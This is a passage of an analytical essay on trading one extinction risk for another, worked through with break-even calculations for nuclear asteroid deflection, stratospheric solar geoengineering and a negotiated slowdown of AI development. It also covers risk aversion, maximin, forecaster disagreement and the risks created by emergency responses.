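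Mogensen argues that to respect people's attitudes to risk, we must judge how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own attitude, and then combine the results. We cannot do this for someone who will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way, which is true of nearly everyone in the far future. Respect for their caution therefore gives no clear reason to hasten extinction or to prevent it.

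Pettigrew does not recommend giving money to end humanity. He says he does not know what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the argument's measure of value or its ethics. For policies that trade one extinction risk for another, the argument matters mainly as a warning that risk aversion can make K negative even for people who expect the future to be good on average.

### Judging by the worst outcome

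Maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, is the most extreme form of this caution. In the risk-weighted formula, it gives every uncertain improvement zero weight, so only u₁ remains.

Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes, so it ranks an option that could end in extinction below one that could not. If both could, it ranks them equally. The engineers' system has a 4% chance of killing everyone and the standing danger has a 10% chance, but they tie under maximin because the worst outcome of each is extinction. Even a plan certain to kill everyone would tie with them. Comparing the second-worst outcomes would break some ties, but it would still not take the probabilities of extinction into account.

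If a future worse than extinction is possible, maximin can then rank the options, but the ranking is extreme. Under maximin, certain, painless extinction would be better than any option with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that future.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Maximin is appealing because it requires no probabilities, and for many extinction risks nobody can give a precise one. But we can often compare two risks without precise probabilities. If experts agree only that the standing danger carries a risk of 5% to 20% and the system a risk of 1% to 4%, the system is safer whichever estimates are right.

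Overlapping risk ranges do not always prevent a decision. Suppose the danger carries a risk of 5% to 20% and the system 2% to 8%, and the main uncertainty is how well people would cope with any disaster. If the system would be 40% as dangerous as doing nothing however well they coped, it is safer on every estimate. Officials should therefore compare the two options under each hypothesis about the world, not just compare their overall ranges.

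If the uncertainties are unrelated, the system could be the more dangerous option, with a risk of 8% against 5% for the alternative. Wilkinson notes that some theories of imprecise probability imply indifference between close options, while others leave their ranking indeterminate. Another rule picks the option whose highest credible risk is lower, which here is the system, at 8% against 20%. Unlike maximin, this rule can rank two options that might both end in extinction. But it gives great power to whoever supplies the most pessimistic estimate. A single expert who thought the system's risk might be 25% would reverse the decision, even if all the others disagreed.

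A break-even calculation requires less precision. If officials are fairly confident that the standing danger is about 12%, they need only judge whether the system's risk is above or below 12%, which they may be able to do even when they cannot say whether it is 1% or 8%.

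## Three cases: asteroid deflection, solar geoengineering and slowing AI

The officials in the last example were fairly confident that the standing danger was about 12%. Policymakers rarely have even one figure that firm. Asteroid defence comes closest, because researchers have probably measured the risk of a collision better than that of any other global catastrophe. They can at least simulate the physics of solar geoengineering, but they have to rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate the risks of AI.

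### Keeping nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids

A nuclear explosion might be able to deflect a large asteroid on course for Earth. Governments would need nuclear explosives to do this, and these are the same devices as nuclear weapons. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines whether a deflection programme would reduce the danger from asteroids by more than it increased the danger of nuclear war and other violent conflict.

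The danger from asteroids is small. Governments also have non-nuclear methods, such as ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft, and Baum concludes that they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare. Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 a century. If asteroids make up a tenth of this and nuclear explosives would remove half of the asteroid risk, the programme would lower existential risk by one in 200,000 a century.

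Survivors of a nuclear war would probably recover, but such a war is far more likely than a large impact. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024), a study of solar geoengineering, cites a model that puts the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, or about 60% over a century. If one such war in a hundred permanently ended civilisation, the deflection programme would break even when it raised the chance of war over the century from about 60% to 60.05%, a change too small to detect.

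It is unclear whether keeping nuclear explosives for asteroid deflection would raise or lower the danger from war. Nuclear weapons make a major war worse, but they may also deter governments from starting one. If deterrence prevents enough wars, keeping the explosives reduces both dangers and there is no trade-off. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the article, Baum thinks, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to raise the total risk.

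The answer depends partly on what the nuclear powers would do otherwise. If they intend to keep thousands of warheads anyway, setting a few aside for asteroids adds little danger. The programme does more harm if it gives them a reason not to disarm. That concern is realistic, since Scientific American described a NASA report on deflection, which Congress ordered in 2005, as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons.

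The explosives might also fail to help. The planetary astronomers Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky argue that a nuclear blast would probably make matters worse. Governments might also fail to agree to use the explosives in time. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an exercise with an imaginary asteroid in which a controversy over nuclear devices lasted until it was too late to send any. Of the six spacecraft sent to ram the asteroid, three failed and the other three accidentally broke it into pieces.

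Even the asteroid risk is less certain than it appears from the astronomy alone. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, found that researchers concentrate on the physical effects of an impact and leave out some of the human ones, such as the possibility that a government mistakes an exploding asteroid for an attack and starts a nuclear war. Having fewer warheads ready to launch would therefore reduce this part of the asteroid risk too.

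### Cooling the planet with reflective particles

Governments could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) reports estimates that this might cost as little as several billion dollars a year and take about ten years to set up. The particles fall out of the air within about five years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. In simulations, stopping the spraying makes temperatures rise by about 2 °C a decade, ten times the present rate, until the planet is as warm as it would have been without the particles.

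That sudden rewarming gives everyone a strong reason to keep spraying. Baum and colleagues therefore worry about a pandemic or nuclear war that leaves nobody able to continue, because the survivors would face a second catastrophe while still weak from the first. Farmers might not know which crops to plant from one year to the next, and worldwide crop failure could end in extinction. If many countries could each do the spraying, only an enormous disaster would stop them all. The Second World War would not have been enough, since it left major industrial countries intact.

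Baum and colleagues reduce the decision to a comparison of two risks. One is the chance that climate change alone permanently destroys advanced civilisation. The other is the chance that civilisation collapses and the rewarming that follows prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that climate change has a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation over the next century if no other disaster strikes, and that there is a 10% chance of a collapse large enough to stop the spraying. The survivors' chance of never recovering is 2% without the rewarming and 10% with it.

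Spraying then removes 90% × 0.5% = 0.45 percentage points of existential risk and adds 10% × 8% = 0.8 points, so it does more harm than good. The added and removed risks would be equal if the chance of a collapse were about 6%. Yet there is a 90% chance that no collapse would occur and spraying would spare people a century of worsening heat. Baum and colleagues expect that many would want to accept the risk. They therefore suggest that it might be better not to develop the technology at all, so that later governments are not tempted to use it.

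The spraying is reversible if governments phase it out slowly while they bring greenhouse gases down, which could take decades. Tang and Kemp call the danger during those decades a latent risk, one that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. They do not think, on present evidence, that the direct ecological effects of spraying would be catastrophic. They think spraying makes the likely outcomes of climate change milder but the unlikely ones much worse.

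They add solar storms to the possible triggers. A repeat of the 1859 storm could disrupt electricity supplies for months or years and disable the aircraft and satellites that the spraying would probably depend on.

Critics think Tang and Kemp's fear of rewarming is exaggerated, because governments would have several months to restart the spraying before temperatures began to rise sharply. They also argue that spraying is so cheap that governments could afford it even after losing three-quarters of their national income. Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to do things that are obviously worth the money. By one estimate, three billion extra doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, but production stayed low.

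The critics' better argument is that the spraying may never mask much warming. Tang and Kemp cite estimates suggesting that stopping would cause no dangerous jump in temperature if the particles were masking less than about 0.3 or 0.4 °C. But they expect governments to turn to spraying in an emergency, when they would need to mask far more. More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* mentions that rapid rewarming could also shut down the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation or release carbon from frozen soils.

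Climate models can narrow the range for how fast the planet would rewarm, but they cannot predict how survivors of a collapse would cope with it. In the example, whether spraying is worthwhile depends heavily on how well they would cope. If the rewarming raised the chance of never recovering from 2% to only 4%, spraying would add 0.2 percentage points of risk and would be worthwhile.

### Slowing the development of AI

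Slowing AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but humanity would face its other dangers for longer without help from superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends this trade. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree on a "verified slowdown", and several companies in different countries would develop AI gradually and openly instead of racing in secret. They would share almost everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rodriguez and Cox add that the agreement would ban runaway self-improvement by AI and aim to keep the whole process reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year.

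Suppose launching superintelligence in 2030 carries a 10% risk of extinction. The table shows how much research during a ten-year delay would have to reduce that risk to leave humanity's chance of survival unchanged. The table counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

| What happens during the delay | Break-even launch risk in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 9.1% |
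| Other dangers carry 0.5% a year | 5.4% |
| Other dangers carry 1% a year | 0.5% |
| 0.1% a year, and a 2% chance that the slowdown leads to permanent tyranny | 7.2% |
| 0.1% a year, and a 20% chance that careless developers take the lead and launch in 2040 at a risk of 25% | 5.1% |

A decade of research has to remove only about a tenth of the danger in the first row, but nearly all of it in the third. In the last row, the 5.1% applies to the careful developers, who launch if they keep the lead. If their chance of losing the lead were above 36%, the delay would do harm even if their own system became perfectly safe.

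The background hazard in the scenario is hard to estimate because an economy that doubles every year, with AI well beyond today's, could help people end pandemics or build new weapons. Power could become dangerously concentrated with or without a slowdown. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the new plan is meant to spread power widely. But a slowdown also requires inspectors and someone with the authority to stop a company, and that authority could remain after it is no longer needed.

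*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, an online essay, objects that a shared danger does not settle which country keeps the lead in AI. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's advantage as containment. If this objection is right, a real agreement would probably be weaker than the one in the scenario, and the outcome in the last row of the table would become more likely.

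Semafor reports a different criticism from people who want AI to advance faster. They dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for a slowdown does not require certainty, since a 10% risk is enough in most rows of the table, provided research can reduce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Semafor that his group is not against growth, but that people must avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits.

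A government can also act alone. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for using domestic regulation to pace American AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters for extinction risk because a dangerous enough system might do its damage before it is released.

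Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed. It would let a government body limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow the body to ban fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest problem is delay, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A national law also leaves foreign developers free to continue. It works best while the country's own companies have a lead they can use up, and Bostrom thinks any such lead is only a few months.

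A slowdown is easier to undo than a launch, as long as the agreement has not become permanent. The conclusion would change if researchers found that extra time does little to improve safety, or if the other dangers turned out to be much greater than 0.1% a year.

### How far the estimates disagree

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) lists estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century, including Ord's one in six and another of more than one in four. It also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who gives even odds of collapse or extinction by 2100. These figures differ partly because they cover different outcomes. Rees's includes collapses from which people might recover, and Ord's includes futures in which humanity survives, although journalists often report it as the chance of extinction.

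Forecasters disagree just as much about extinction alone. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, debated such risks for months. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Public estimates also vary, and the median that Coleman and colleagues found in China was three times the American one.

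In all three cases, forecasters disagree by more than the difference in risk that a government has to weigh. Specialists and superforecasters differ by five percentage points, which is 10,000 times the benefit of nuclear deflection in the example and six times the risk that spraying adds. On AI, they differ by 2.6 points, nearly three times the reduction that a slowdown has to achieve in the first row of the table.

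This need not make a decision impossible, because people who are pessimistic about one danger tend to be pessimistic about the others. If we spread the tournament's non-AI risk evenly over the years to 2100, and treat the AI risk as the risk of a launch, a ten-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points of non-AI risk by the specialists' figures and about 0.08 by the superforecasters'. To offset this, the delay must remove an eighth of the AI risk by the specialists' figures, or a fifth by the superforecasters'. The specialists' estimate of AI risk is eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups would require quite similar proportional reductions to justify a slowdown.

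An official who mixed the two sets of figures could badly misjudge whether the delay is worthwhile. With the superforecasters' estimate for AI and the specialists' estimate for everything else, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe. With the opposite combination, it would be worthwhile if it removed only about 3% of the AI risk.

Disagreement matters more when it affects only one side of the comparison. Tang and Kemp report estimates of the chance of a severe solar storm over the next decade or so that range from 0.46% to 20.3%. Over a century, that range becomes 4.5% to 90%. If one such storm in ten caused a collapse that stopped the spraying, the chance of a collapse from storms alone would be between 0.45% and 9%. The break-even figure of 6% falls inside that range, so whether to cool the planet could depend on which storm estimate is used.

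### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp use the term response risk for the danger that comes from measures taken against a threat. Examples are nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids and sudden rewarming after solar geoengineering stops. Climate scientists already include response risk in their assessments, along with the hazard itself and people's exposure and vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp are mainly concerned with political harm, which calculations of extinction risk easily miss.

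Cremer and Kemp fear that a threat to human existence would be the perfect excuse for emergency powers. The danger of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to surround its weapons with great secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this made anyone safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments that handle disasters badly may also use these powers more.

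The longer a policy has to work, the greater its response risk. Tang and Kemp think governments would have to manage the spraying almost perfectly for several decades. If they had a 99% chance of managing it well each year, the chance of 50 good years in a row would be about 61%. A break-even calculation that assumes competent management throughout applies only to those 61% of cases.

Cremer and Kemp argue that many existential-risk scholars run a high response risk themselves. These scholars regard permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so they prefer developing dangerous technologies in a careful order to banning them. Cremer and Kemp want them to take bans and moratoriums more seriously. As evidence that restraint is possible, they cite the 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. However, weather modification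 is an unreliable weapon and easy to give up, whereas AI could bring enormous profits and military advantages.

Bans also carry response risk, because someone has to enforce them. A moratorium on AI might need the kind of surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear. They propose letting a much wider public decide which risks are worth taking. That would make the choice more legitimate and might restrain officials who want emergency powers, but a vote cannot establish how large the risks are.

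### Looking for a third policy

A risky policy can be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake if a safer one is available. Suppose humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction. One policy would eliminate that risk but add a new 1% risk of extinction. Another would remove three-quarters of the original risk and add none. The risky policy improves the chance of survival by one percentage point, and the safer one improves it by 1.5.

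Officials should look for the safer policy first because enacting it weakens the case for the risky one. Once they have enacted the safer policy, only 0.5 points of the original danger remain, so the risky policy can remove at most 0.5 points but still adds 1 point. Officials who began with the risky policy could not switch to the safer one if the risky policy ended in extinction.

Several policies could improve asteroid defence without adding weapons. Better telescopes could find asteroids earlier, when governments have time for non-nuclear methods and for a second attempt if the first fails. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) finds no need for new nuclear designs against the most probable threats, and no sign that stationing devices in space would help. Countries that still have warheads could therefore agree in advance on when to use one against an asteroid, which would address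 the delay in the exercise.

For geoengineering, Baum and colleagues suggest using a thinner layer of particles. In the earlier example, spraying removed 0.45 points of existential risk and added 0.8. Suppose a thinner layer would remove only 60% as much climate risk, but a sudden stop would raise the survivors' chance of never recovering from 2% to only 4%. The thinner layer would then remove 0.27 points and add 0.2, so it would be better than not spraying. Baum and colleagues also recommend giving many countries the ability to spray, so that some could continue if others collapsed, and supporting communities that could feed themselves after any global disaster.

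Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces the damage from climate change if nobody uses solar geoengineering, and the rewarming if somebody starts it and then stops. Baum and colleagues admit that cuts could weaken the economy and leave people more exposed to other shocks, but they expect the total risk to fall. Even a third policy that looks safe has to be judged by its effect on total risk, as the other two are.

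A government could try to get most of the benefit of slowing AI from narrower measures, such as testing models before companies use them or limiting automated AI research. These would leave more of the industry free to continue, but they might not give safety researchers enough time. If a long slowdown were still necessary, better protection against pandemics and nuclear war would make it less dangerous. Halving the background hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year would raise the break-even launch risk in 2040 from 0.5% to 5.4%.

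A safer policy is not a real alternative if it would come too late or if nobody would adopt it. Suppose, in the first example, that the third policy has only a 40% chance of adoption. It then removes 0.6 points of risk on average, less than the one point that the risky policy removes. But if officials try the safer policy first and can fall back on the risky one, they should expect to remove 1.2 points, so trying it first is worthwhile if the delay adds less than 0.2 points of risk. If the chance of adoption were 10%, as a pessimist might say of deep cuts in emissions, the delay could add no more than 0.05 points.
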